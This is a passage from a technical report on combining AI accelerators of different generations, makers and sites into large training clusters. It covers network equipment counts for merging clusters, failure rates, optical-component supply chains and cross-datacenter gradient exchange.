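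In the AMD–Nvidia result, the figures of 98% and 94% must refer to speed per chip, because the mixed system had 16 chips and the all-Nvidia baseline only eight. An all-AMD server ran at about 97% and 92% of the Nvidia server's speed, so combining the two without any loss would have given about 99% and 96%. Mixing the two makers' chips therefore reduced speed by 2% or less.

That is strong evidence that the two kinds of chip can exchange data efficiently, but it provides almost no information about chips of very different speeds. Hu and colleagues also limited the mixing to the boundary between two pipeline stages. Even so, training repeatedly froze during development, and they had to debug it extensively before it ran reliably.

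Uneven shares have helped less in practice than in the worked example. With equal numbers of H100s and A100s, shares proportional to rated speed should make training about twice as fast as equal shares. Liang and colleagues gained only 11% on average. They were training on very long texts, which requires heavy traffic between chips, and dividing the arithmetic better does not speed up a slow network. Tao and colleagues tested uneven shares on eight A100s and eight H100s. The time per batch fell from 34 to 23 seconds when training Mixtral, but only from 18 to 16 seconds when training Qwen3.

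Liang and colleagues also simulated larger clusters and found that a mixed cluster came within about 0.5% of a uniform one with similar total speed. The test was not demanding, because H100s supplied more than 90% of the mixed cluster's computing power.

The measurements suggest that well-connected islands using the same number format lose between 1% and 11% of their combined speed. With slow links or very little memory, the loss can be large enough to make the older chips useless.

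### From a thousand chips to a hundred thousand

The largest of these mixed jobs, run by Yu and colleagues, used 1,024 Ascend 910B chips, and the fastest version of the chip is only 1.34 times as fast as the slowest they used. Training Grok 4 may have required about 100,000 H100s at a time, roughly a hundred times as many. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated up to 2.4 million chips but trained on only about a thousand.

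Some things would be easier at the larger scale because companies buy accelerators in bulk, so a large fleet contains a few very large groups of identical chips rather than a random mix. Planning would also be manageable. Liang's planning software took 9 seconds to divide the work among 128 chips and 444 seconds for 1,024. If the time kept growing at that rate, a plan for 100,000 chips would take about four weeks. But a developer could treat each rack of 72 identical chips as one unit, leaving about 1,400 units and cutting the time to roughly 15 minutes.

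Faults would be a bigger problem. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team modelled a fleet of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average. A single synchronised group did useful work 58% of the time, even though it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. When the fleet was split into sixteen independent groups, the figure rose to 93%. The model assumed that all chips ran at the same speed, so a mixed fleet in one synchronised group would probably do worse than 58%.

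Large developers have generally avoided mixing chip generations. Kumar and colleagues report that Meta and Alibaba train their language models on uniform clusters, and Reflection used only GB300 chips for Beam's reinforcement learning. These companies could obtain enough matching chips, so their choices show that uniform clusters are more convenient, but not that a large mixed run would fail.

The most important gap in the evidence is on combining chips from different makers. TPUs and Trainium chips provide far more of the world's computing capacity than AMD's chips, but the only cross-maker test here used 16 chips from AMD and Nvidia. Guo and colleagues say their design could be adapted to AMD chips and TPUs, but they tested it only on Nvidia chips. A developer who had to combine TPUs with Nvidia chips would probably do best to keep each kind in a separate group with a complete copy of the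 model, and exchange only gradients or merged parameters between groups.

### When old chips are not worth adding

Adding old chips raises a cluster's total capacity, but it may also slow down the chips already there. If the old chips add a fraction *a* to capacity and mixing costs a fraction *c* of the combined speed, the job gets faster only if:

(1 + *a*) × (1 − *c*) > 1, or *c* < *a* / (1 + *a*)

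Hopper chips made up about 11% of the capacity sold by September 2026. If a developer were training one model on every other chip in the world, adding all the Hoppers would be worthwhile as long as mixing generations reduced the total speed by less than 11%. If the newer chips used 4-bit numbers, the Hoppers would contribute a smaller share, so the acceptable loss would be lower. All the A100s together make up less than 1% of the stock, so adding them would be worthwhile only if the loss were below 1%.

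Small clusters show the same effect. Tao and colleagues compared two plans for training a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of V100s and T4s. Each batch took 12.2 seconds with all the chips and 5.8 seconds with only the V100s.

Older chips use more electricity for each operation, but they can still serve users or generate attempts for reinforcement learning without slowing down anything else. For a developer with plenty of Blackwell chips, these will usually be better uses of A100s, and sometimes of H100s, than training a model alongside the newer chips.

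Mixing chips makes more sense when no single type dominates. In China, much of the stock comes from two makers, Huawei and Nvidia. If a Chinese developer had equal capacity from each, a training job using both would run faster than on either alone, even if mixing wasted 40% of their combined speed.

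## The network that turns separate servers into one cluster

Four clusters of 25,000 accelerators each can train one model as a cluster of 100,000 only if a fast network joins them. Merging them always takes new cabling, and with some equipment it also takes thousands more switches. A training job on the merged cluster will fail more often than a job on any one of the four.

### From chip to chip

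Chips in the same Nvidia rack exchange data over NVLink, through switches inside the rack. To leave the rack, data goes from the chip to a network card and then to an optical transceiver, which turns the electrical signal into light. A fibre carries the light to a switch, where a second transceiver turns it back into an electrical signal. The switch forwards the data to its destination, or to another switch if the destination is further away.

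The table compares the two networks using figures from StorageReview for Blackwell Ultra, Nvidia for Rubin and AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* for Trainium3. The scale-out figures count traffic in both directions.

| Chip | Chips in one scale-up group | Scale-up speed per chip (GB/s) | Scale-out speed per chip (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 72 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 72 | 3,000 | 450 |
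| Amazon Trainium3 | 64 or 144 | 2,200 | 50 |

A Blackwell Ultra chip can therefore exchange data nine times as fast within its rack as outside it, and a Trainium3 chip more than 40 times as fast.

Longer network links cost more and add delay. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that copper cables reach about 3 metres and the cheapest transceivers about 50 metres. Transceivers that reach between 500 metres and 2 kilometres can cost 2.5 times as much as the cheapest ones, and those with a longer range more than ten times as much. A developer who joined clusters in separate buildings could not reuse the short-range parts for the links between them.

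*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that Meta built to train its Llama 4 models. Messages between racks in the same zone of a building have seven times the delay of messages within one rack. That multiple rises to 15 between zones and 30 between buildings.

### Why more layers need more equipment per chip

Most large GPU clusters use a layered design called a fat tree or Clos network. If every switch has 64 ports, each bottom switch connects 32 down to accelerators and 32 up to the next layer, so as much data can go up as comes in from below. Top-layer switches have nothing above them, so they use all 64 ports to connect downwards.

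Two layers of 64-port switches can connect up to 2,048 accelerators, and three layers can connect up to 65,536. With *k* ports per switch, the limits are *k*²/2 and *k*³/4.

Every layer below the top needs 2*N*/*k* switches for *N* accelerators, because only half of each switch's ports face down. The top layer needs *N*/*k*. A network with *L* layers therefore needs:

**switches = (2*L* − 1) × *N* / *k***

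Each layer also adds one link per accelerator, and every optical link needs a transceiver at both ends. A network with two layers therefore needs four transceivers per accelerator, one with three layers needs six, and one with four needs eight.

The formula matches the equipment lists in Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for clusters of H100s. Doubling a cluster from 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs more than triples the number of switches it needs, from 96 in two layers to 320 in three.

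### What it takes to merge four clusters

The table gives the equipment needed to connect a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 accelerators with each of three types of switch. Each accelerator has one network card that carries 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) in each direction, every link is optical, and the network runs at full speed between any two chips. The figures are rounded, and transceivers are counted as 800 Gb/s modules.

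| Switch | Four clusters of 25,000 | One cluster of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 ports of 800 Gb/s | 3 layers, 7,800 switches, 600,000 transceivers | 4 layers, 10,900 switches, 800,000 transceivers |
| 128 ports of 800 Gb/s | 3 layers, 3,900 switches, 600,000 transceivers | 3 layers, 3,900 switches, 600,000 transceivers |
| 512 ports of 100 Gb/s, in eight separate networks | 2 layers, 4,700 switches, 400,000 transceivers | 2 layers, 4,700 switches, 400,000 transceivers |

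With 64-port switches, the merger requires about 3,100 more switches and 200,000 more transceivers, at a time when both might be scarce. Half of the new switches form the fourth layer, and the other half go into the third, where each switch has to give up half of its downward ports to connect to the fourth.

Nvidia has begun delivering Spectrum-6 switches, which have 128 ports of 800 Gb/s each, for a total capacity of 102.4 terabits per second. Three layers of these switches can connect more than 500,000 accelerators, so three are enough for a cluster of 100,000.

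*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a design with eight networks, which OpenAI and Microsoft use in some of their largest clusters. The design splits each 800 Gb/s network card into eight 100 Gb/s ports and connects each port to a different network, or plane. A switch with 64 ports at 800 Gb/s can instead have 512 at 100 Gb/s, so two layers of switches can connect 131,072 accelerators.

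Merging clusters with either of the newer designs requires no extra switches, but technicians must reconnect about three-quarters of the cables between the top two layers, because each top switch that served one cluster now has to connect to all four. If the clusters are in different buildings, those links need longer fibres and often new transceivers.

### Saving equipment with thinner links

Operators can use less equipment by giving the top layer less capacity than the layers below. In Meta's Llama 3 network, the capacity between zones was one-seventh of that within them. At the same 7:1 ratio, joining the four clusters in the 64-port example would take about 450 extra switches and 29,000 extra transceivers, a seventh of what full capacity would require.

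How much the low-bandwidth links slow training depends on what data they carry. Meta keeps each copy of the model within one zone or building, so only the gradients that the copies exchange have to travel further (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*).

A rough calculation shows why this works. If 1,000 GPUs share each copy of a 500-billion-parameter model, each GPU handles one gigabyte of the one-terabyte gradient and has to send about two gigabytes to combine its share with those from the other copies. That takes 20 milliseconds at 800 Gb/s and 140 milliseconds at a seventh of that speed. A batch in Meta's 100,000-GPU job took about 20 seconds, so the slower links would add less than 1% to training time, even if the GPUs sat idle during the transfer. With two-second batches, they would add about 6%.

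Each batch takes less time when a developer adds chips without enlarging the batch. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) modelled this for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Halving the network speed made no difference with up to 2,048 GPUs, but with 4,096 it made training 1.64 times slower.

Models also differ in how much network speed they need. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real jobs to estimate how running time would change on slower networks. xAI's Grok-1 would run at nearly the same speed over a wide range of network speeds, whereas the 70-billion-parameter Llama would slow down as soon as bandwidth fell. The study covered at most 4,096 GPUs, so it is only a rough guide to a cluster of 100,000.

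Meta changed the ratio from 7:1 to 2.8:1 for Llama 4, which suggests that 7:1 provided too little bandwidth for its largest jobs. Si and colleagues say the new ratio gave better support for combining several kinds of parallelism. In the 64-port example, a 2.8:1 ratio would require about 1,100 extra switches and 71,000 extra transceivers.

### Networks that do not fit together

The worked example assumes that all four clusters use the same kind of network. Many Nvidia clusters use InfiniBand, a type of network developed for supercomputers, and many others use Ethernet, which needs different switches. Nvidia's Rubin racks can connect to either, so a developer converting a Rubin cluster from one to the other could probably keep the network cards but not the switches.

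Operators can also join InfiniBand clusters through the front-end network, the ordinary Ethernet that servers use to load data. Patel and Nishball report that one major company trained across several InfiniBand clusters this way. They put the front-end network's capacity at only 100 or 200 Gb/s per server, compared with 3,200 for the eight InfiniBand cards in an H100 server. It can carry gradients between copies of a model, but not the heavier traffic within a copy, and the gradients compete with training data for capacity.

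Differences in port speed are easier to handle. H100 servers generally have 400 Gb/s network cards, while Blackwell Ultra servers have 800 Gb/s cards and Rubin servers have 1,600 Gb/s cards. According to *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026), a 102.4 Tb/s switch can serve 64 ports at 1,600 Gb/s, 128 at 800 Gb/s or 256 at 400 Gb/s. Older servers can therefore join a newer network, though each link runs only as fast as its slower end.

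The eight-plane design is more demanding because the network cards have to spread each message over many paths and reassemble it. OpenAI, Microsoft and their suppliers wrote a protocol called MRC to do this and built it into four recent cards from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Nvidia's ConnectX-7, the usual card in H100 servers, is not one of them, so an H100 cluster might need 100,000 new cards to join such a network on equal terms with 100,000 newer chips.

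TPU networks are hard to extend. In Google's TPU 8t, each chip links directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around (a torus). Data passes from chip to chip, and there is no switch layer to enlarge. *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the longest route, which works out to about 32 steps for 9,600 chips and 70 for 100,000. The longest route in a three-layer fat tree is at most six steps.

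Google therefore stops the torus at 9,600 chips and joins these groups with a switched network called Virgo. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) say in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that one Virgo network can link more than 134,000 chips in two layers, and that Google's software can train on over a million chips across several clusters. Virgo is of limited help with older chips because Google designs the network alongside each new generation of accelerators, according to Siman-Tov and Singh (2026) in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*. Earlier TPUs used Google's general data center network, ServeTheHome reports.

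Amazon has its own scale-up links, NeuronLink, and scale-out system, EFA. The next Trainium chip should support Nvidia's NVLink, according to Converge Digest, but that would not help Trainium chips already installed. In a run that mixed TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia chips, the groups of different chips would have to exchange gradients over ordinary Ethernet.

### Waiting and breaking down

Even a working network delays larger jobs more often, because each exchange lasts as long as its slowest transfer. If one transfer in a million is badly delayed and every chip makes one transfer per exchange, about 2.5% of exchanges would include a delay with 25,000 chips, and about 9.5% would with 100,000 chips.

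Hardware failures do more damage, because one broken GPU forces the whole job to restart from its last saved state. Meta has published figures for three sizes of job. *Chameleon* (2025) gives the interruptions for Llama 3.1, and Salpekar and colleagues describe the two larger jobs.

| GPUs | Average time between interruptions | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 (Llama 3.1, 2024) | 3 hours | not given |
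| 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |

The 2.6-hour figure follows from Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, with eight GPUs per server. At that rate, a job with 100,000 GPUs would stop every 50 minutes. Meta's figure is 18 minutes, so the larger cluster must also have had more failures per server.

Restarting a larger job takes longer too. Meta's GPUs took 17 seconds to set up their connections in a job of 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds in a job of 98,000. The whole restart took up to ten minutes at the larger size. If a job stops every 18 minutes and needs ten of them to restart, it trains for only eight, or 44% of the time.

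Network faults caused only about 5% of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, while faulty GPU memory caused 23%. A better network would therefore prevent few of these failures, but it can stop small faults from becoming interruptions. Araujo and colleagues describe a job on 50,000 GPUs in which a transceiver failed repeatedly for about a minute. Training slowed by a quarter and then recovered without a restart. When a switch failed during a job on 75,000 GPUs, the cards sent data around it and the job lost almost no speed.

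Meta handled the other failures by letting healthy copies of the model keep training while a broken one restarts. It divided the job into 10 to 20 copies, each on thousands of GPUs. When one copy fails, the others drop it from the gradient exchange. Once restarted, it fetches the current parameters from a healthy copy. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant harm to the finished model, but they tested for it on only 256 GPUs.

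The gain from merging clusters depends heavily on how much of the time the merged cluster spends training. A cluster of 25,000 GPUs that trains 96% of the time does the work of 24,000 training without interruption. At Meta's original 44%, a merged cluster of 100,000 does the work of 44,000, so four times the hardware trains a model only 1.8 times as fast. With Meta's remedy, the merged cluster trains about 3.3 times as fast as the smaller one.

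## Whether switches, optical modules and network cards could still be obtained

Merging four clusters of 25,000 accelerators can take 3,100 extra switches and 200,000 extra transceivers. Whether a developer could still buy them would depend on why the supply of new accelerators had been cut off. A war or earthquake in Taiwan would also cut off most new network chips. If only accelerators were cut off, network equipment would probably become easier to get within months, because AI companies buy most of it to connect new accelerators.

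### Where the parts come from

A switch contains a large chip that forwards data, and a network card contains a smaller one that sends and receives it. A fast optical module usually contains several lasers and a signal processor that corrects distortion.

The American chip designers Broadcom, Nvidia and Marvell supply most of the switch chips in AI clusters, and Broadcom and Marvell lead in signal processors. All three outsource the manufacturing of these chips, mainly to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's accelerators. According to Broadcom's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for the year to November 2025, TSMC produced about 95% of the wafers (the discs that factories cut into chips) that Broadcom bought from outside manufacturers. The figure covers all of Broadcom's products, but it leaves little room for anyone else to make the network chips. Broadcom also says that it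 designs most products for one factory, and that qualifying another manufacturer is slow and often expensive.

Factories in Taiwan also make most of Marvell's products, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises company filings. Marvell's *Form 10-K* lists natural disasters there among the risks to its manufacturing partners. TSMC has also made Nvidia's recent switch and network card chips.

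The lasers in optical modules are made from indium phosphide because silicon can guide light but cannot produce it efficiently. Output is hard to expand because factories still use indium phosphide wafers only 2 to 4 inches across, compared with 12 inches for silicon, according to 许 in *InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告：光互联成AI新瓶颈*. The American company Lumentum makes its lasers in Japan and Britain, and Broadcom makes its lasers mostly in the United States and Singapore. The research firm TrendForce expects these two companies and Japan's Sumitomo Electric to have 55% of the market in 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers*.

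Chinese companies supply most finished transceivers. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) puts their market share at 56%, while *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an estimate of nearly two-thirds from the research firm Counterpoint. A halt to shipments from China would remove less of the supply than these shares suggest, because the two largest Chinese makers, Innolight and Eoptolink, also have factories in Thailand. The contract manufacturer Fabrinet has factories there too, and the American company Coherent has plants in Malaysia.

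### Three cutoffs compared

| Part | Taiwan disruption | Chinese export restrictions on optics | US controls on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch and network card chips | New supply nearly stops | Little direct effect | China loses the leading suppliers |
| Signal processors | New supply nearly stops | Little direct effect | China loses the leading suppliers |
| Lasers | Most production continues | Raw wafers may run short | China loses most of the fastest types |
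| Finished transceivers | Production falls as signal processors run out | A large part of world supply stops | China keeps its factories but lacks some parts |

After a disruption in Taiwan, module factories elsewhere could work only until they used up existing stocks of signal processors. Some of those stocks are outside Taiwan, as Broadcom stores most of its inventory in Malaysia. Manufacturers could also make more linear pluggable modules, which have no signal processor and rely on the switch chip to correct the signal. Marvell sells parts for these, but intends them for short links with predictable signal quality. A war over Taiwan might also end trade with China, which would stop much of the module assembly.

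Chinese restrictions on optical parts alone would not cut off the supply of accelerators, so they would give developers no new reason to pool. If another measure did cut off that supply, the restrictions would make pooling harder. They could also affect lasers made outside China, because China has required export licences since February 2025 for the indium phosphide used to make them. In July 2026 Lumentum agreed to buy indium phosphide wafers until the end of 2031 from AXT, an American company that manufactures in China. Lumentum's lead supplier is Japanese, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn* (2026).

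The United States might cut off Chinese optical modules itself. In August 2026 its communications regulator, the FCC, proposed banning imports of new module models. Li (2026), in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out*, warned that this could leave GPUs idle for lack of modules until Western suppliers had enough capacity. Zhou (2026), in *Small Agency, Big Reach*, describes a US administration trying to restrict Chinese technology without losing supplies it needs, including optical modules.

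American controls aimed at China would deny Chinese developers chips from Broadcom, Marvell and Nvidia, though they would still have plenty of optical module factories at home. They could also lose access to most electro-absorption modulated lasers (EMLs), which suit very fast links and those longer than about 2 kilometres. Lumentum, Broadcom and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric have about 72% of the EML market, so the controls would be fully effective only if Japan joined them.

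### Shortages in 2026

Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said in October 2026 that the company had sold all its output until early 2029. Six months earlier, he had expected it to be sold out only until 2028. According to *GPU ещё можно заказать. Оптику для дата-центров уже расписали до 2029 года* (Antipov, 2026), Lumentum cannot meet about 70% of demand for some products until the end of 2027, or about 30% for others until the end of 2028. *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) reported that indium phosphide was still scarce in late November.

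Module makers have the same difficulty. Applied Optoelectronics, an American company, said in August that demand exceeded its supply by 20–40%. One customer had ordered more than $200 million of 1.6 Tb/s modules and wanted them all by the end of the year. The company could commit to only $70–80 million in the fourth quarter because it lacked components, according to 권 (2026), in *GPU는 쌓이는데 연결할 게 없어…AI 시대 귀해진 '광통신'*.

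Network operators, which buy optical equipment mainly for longer routes, used to wait about three months for delivery. They now typically wait 12 to 15 months, and sometimes 18 or more, according to figures from the operator RETN in *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Demand has exceeded supply even though output is growing very fast. Lumentum's revenue in the quarter to September was 136.5% higher than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026). TrendForce estimates that makers are doubling their combined capacity for the two main types of data center laser in 2026, to about 50.7 million a month. If every 800 Gb/s module used eight 100 Gb/s lasers, that capacity would be enough for about 6 million modules a month. The number could be higher because some designs share one laser among several channels, or it could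 be lower if factories run below capacity.

Manufacturers could not quickly replace a lost source. Hurlston says adding capacity takes three to five years. Even converting an existing factory is slow. Lumentum bought one in North Carolina in March 2026 and does not expect revenue from lasers made there until early 2028.

Existing inventories would last a few months at most. Lumentum held $692 million of inventory in June 2026, or about four months of production, given that the goods it sold that quarter cost about $500 million to make. Some of that inventory was presumably raw materials and unfinished parts, which a data center operator could not use.

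### What operators could reuse

Most of a merged cluster's network is already in place. Every accelerator keeps its network card, and the lower layers of switches stay where they are with their transceivers. The developer would need new cards mainly if it moved older servers to an eight-plane network, and those cards could be very hard to get after a Taiwan disruption.

Equipment delivered for clusters that the cutoff cancelled could supply the missing top layer of the network. The four-cluster example needs roughly as much extra equipment as a cluster of 40,000 accelerators would need for its own three-layer network. If a developer had already received the switches and transceivers for a cluster of that size, but not the chips, it could use that equipment for the merger instead. However, in 2026 accelerators have sometimes arrived before the optics needed to connect them, so there might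 be little spare equipment.

Clusters that serve users are probably a better source. Inference exchanges data mostly within a server or a small group of servers, so an operator could remove the upper network layers and leave the chips working. By the fat-tree formula, a cluster of 25,000 H100s has about 1,950 switches with 64 ports of 400 Gb/s each, about 1,170 of them in the upper two layers. A top layer for the merged cluster with only a seventh of full capacity would need about 450 switches with 800 Gb/s ports, or about 900 with 400 Gb/s ports. One H100 cluster could therefore supply enough switches.

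Older switches would have to match the merged cluster's network type, InfiniBand or Ethernet. Technicians could also unplug the transceivers and use them elsewhere if their range was long enough.

Copper would help less directly, because plain copper cables are too short for the links a merger adds. They could replace optical links between accelerators and their nearest switches, which would free those transceivers for use higher in the network. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, these lowest links use 200,000 transceivers, as many as the new fourth layer needs. But the switches would have to be in the same rack as the accelerators or next to it, and many clusters place them further away. Active copper cables reach further, but they too contain signal processors, such as those Marvell sells, so they would not avoid a shortage of Taiwanese chips.

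Nvidia's newest photonic switches need fewer lasers because the optics are built into the switch. Nvidia says they use a quarter as many lasers per port as conventional equipment. They would help if lasers were the only shortage, but not if TSMC had stopped making switch chips.

Operators would also need spares. If 1% of a merged cluster's 800,000 transceivers failed each year, they would need 8,000 replacements a year. They could get these by dismantling other clusters, but that would leave fewer transceivers each year for further mergers.

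### A second bottleneck or a surplus

Suppose an accident stopped a supplier of accelerator memory but left network factories untouched. The 200,000 transceivers in the example would need about 1.6 million lasers, or 3% of the world's monthly capacity. In August, Applied Optoelectronics alone could make about 200,000 transceivers a month, and it planned to reach 650,000 by the end of the year. Ten such mergers, involving a million accelerators, would use about ten days of the world's laser production.

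The relief would not be immediate, because chips already sold would still need connections. If about 14 million H100e had been sold but were not yet running, as the sales estimates imply, they would be equivalent to 5.6 million chips as fast as Blackwell. At six transceivers each, those chips would need 34 million transceivers, which is more than five months of production at 6 million a month. The real backlog would be smaller, because many of those transceivers must already be in place and Google's TPUs use a different kind of network. Once the backlog cleared, demand would fall sharply, because buyers placed the orders that now run to 2029 expecting accelerators to keep arriving.

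Suppliers would also serve buyers with contracts first. *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material* (James, 2026) reports that Nvidia invested $2 billion in each of Lumentum and Coherent, and that its deal with Lumentum includes access to future capacity. A developer without such agreements might have to buy from Nvidia or a hyperscaler.

A second bottleneck is most likely in a Taiwan disruption. Demand for network equipment would fall, but the supply of new switch chips and signal processors would fall almost to zero. Operators would have to divide a fixed stock of equipment between connecting newly delivered accelerators and merging existing clusters. They would probably connect the new accelerators first, because an extra switch adds more computing power when it brings idle chips into use than when it joins clusters that already work.

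Even without new networking equipment, developers could probably still merge clusters within one building. They could give the network's top layer less capacity and take switches from clusters that serve users. Meta's experience suggests that training would lose little speed if batches were long. Joining clusters in different buildings would be harder, because the longest links between buildings depend on long-range optical modules and often on electro-absorption modulated lasers (EMLs). Dismantled clusters are unlikely to contain many of either.

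## Training one model across distant sites

Google, Meta and Nvidia have each used optical fibre to train one model across several buildings or data centers, and the two sites in Nvidia's test were about 1,000 kilometres apart. Distance alone causes little delay. The amount of data that the sites have to exchange after every batch is the harder problem.

### Splitting each batch between sites

Distant sites usually share a training job through data parallelism, with each site holding at least one complete copy of the model. They combine their gradients using a method Nvidia calls hierarchical all-reduce. The chips within each site first add up their gradients over the local network. The sites then exchange these totals over the long-distance fibre, and each site passes the combined result back to its chips.

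As with mixed chip generations, faster or larger sites can take larger shares of the batch. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) gives the example of a campus with 75,000 GPUs taking a batch three-quarters the size of that taken by a campus with 100,000.

### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) describes a hypothetical run across 23 new data centers in the eastern United States. The data centers would draw 10 gigawatts in total from existing gas power plants, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre would connect the sites in a ring. The sites would hold about 51,000 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each, or roughly 9 million H100e, a quarter of the accelerators running worldwide in December 2026.

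The model would have 72 trillion parameters, of which it would use 4 trillion for each token, and it would train on 2,000 trillion tokens. At 30% utilisation the run would take about 100 days and 5×10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4. Each batch would contain 1.1 billion tokens, so the time available for each one is:

8.64×10⁶ seconds × 1.1×10⁹ tokens per batch ÷ 2×10¹⁵ tokens ≈ 4.8 seconds

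After each batch, every link in the ring has to carry about one full gradient in each direction. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Light in fibre takes 5 microseconds per kilometre, or 24 milliseconds for the whole ring. With links of 6 petabits per second, the exchange takes:

1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second + 0.024 seconds ≈ 0.22 seconds

Even if all the chips sat idle during the exchange, the run would take less than 5% longer. In practice they could start sending the gradients for the model's last layers while still calculating those for the earlier ones.

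Almost nine-tenths of the exchange time comes from data volume rather than distance. The volume is large because the gradient covers all 72 trillion parameters, even though each token uses only one in 18 of them. A model that used all its parameters for every token could do the same arithmetic per token with 4 trillion parameters, and its gradient would take about 11 milliseconds to send.

### Why the size of a batch limits the method

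The design works only if the batches are very large. Each batch of text gives an estimate of how the parameters should change, and a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, the estimate is already so good that doubling the batch doubles the arithmetic but barely improves the update.

A model therefore needs a minimum number of updates, however many chips work on it. If the 10-gigawatt design had twice as many chips for the same model, each batch would take 2.4 seconds. The exchange would be no shorter, so it would add 9% to the training time instead of 4.6%.

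Epoch AI gets its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research suggesting that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the training data. The same rule gives about 95 million tokens for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its developers used batches of up to 63 million tokens. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026), a study from Meta and Harvard, puts the critical size for recent models in the tens of millions. The rule fits current models reasonably well, but Epoch AI's figure extrapolates it to a 10-gigawatt run that would use 135 times as much data as DeepSeek-V3.

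If the critical batch size stayed at 63 million tokens, the chips would finish each batch in 0.27 seconds and then spend 0.22 seconds on the exchange. With no overlap between the two, the run would take 1.8 times as long as at a single site.

### What would carry over to existing sites

Fibre delay, gradient size and critical batch size would be the same for existing sites. Their servers' network cards would probably be fast enough. Epoch AI calculates that the smallest of its 23 sites would have 44 petabits per second of network card capacity, several times what that site's two long-distance links need.

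Epoch AI's design uses new fibre and new equipment attached to it. The institute prices the fibre, trenches and switches at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings, but this excludes the optical modules. A link of 6 petabits per second needs 7,500 modules of 800 Gb/s at each end, so a ring of 23 links needs about 345,000. These would have to be long-range modules, which depend on signal processors from Taiwan.

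Epoch AI could also choose where to put the data centers in its design, while a developer pooling existing chips has to connect sites wherever they are. An ocean between them would be a serious obstacle. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, carries 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what one link in the design needs. Sending the 72-trillion-parameter model's gradient through it would take almost six seconds.

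### Runs across several sites so far

| Run | Chips | Sites | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini Ultra | A large fleet of TPUv4s | Several data centers | Useful work 97% of the time |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 TPUv5p chips | Several data centers, probably close together | Computing 93.4% of the time |
| Meta, Llama 4 | More than 100,000 GPUs | Several buildings | Loss of speed not given |
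| Nvidia, Nemotron-4 340B | 3,072 GPUs | Chicago and northern Virginia, 1,000 km apart | Just under 4% slower than one site |

Google was training across data centres by 2023. According to *Gemini* (2023), its network was fast enough to synchronise copies of the model after every batch. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with newer chips. Google hasn't said how far apart the sites were, but Epoch AI suspects that the Gemini 2.5 run used two to four neighbouring buildings. That run spent a smaller share of its time computing than the Gemini Ultra run did, but *Gemini 2.5* attributes the lost time to hardware failures and recovery from them. These shares don't show how much exchanging data between sites slowed each batch.

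OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, according to *multicluster training*, a web page that collects such reports.

Nvidia's test is the clearest measurement of how much distance slows training. The company trained a 340-billion-parameter model in one data center, then repeated the run with the GPUs split evenly between two data centers with a round-trip signal time of 21 milliseconds. GPU utilization fell only from 51% to 49%, because the sites exchanged most of their data while the chips were calculating. The test was small, however. A hundred thousand GPUs would process the same batch about 33 times as fast, which would leave far less time to exchange data during the calculations.

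Li and colleagues simulated a job of that size on Meta's network. When they raised the delay between buildings from 50 microseconds to 1,000 (equivalent to roughly 200 kilometres of fibre), each batch took 7% longer. When the network also lost 0.02% of its data packets, the increase was 30%. Lost packets are a realistic problem, since Meta loses them more than 20 times as often between regions as within a building.

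Pipeline parallelism, which places some of the model's layers in each cluster, is sometimes faster than data parallelism. Li and colleagues compared the two on a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts, which are groups of parameters that each process only some of the tokens. When the link between clusters had a sixteenth of full capacity, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster, because the gradient that data parallelism exchanges grows with the number of experts, while the intermediate results that pass between layers do not. For a 17-billion-parameter model without experts, data parallelism was 28% faster on a similarly restricted link.

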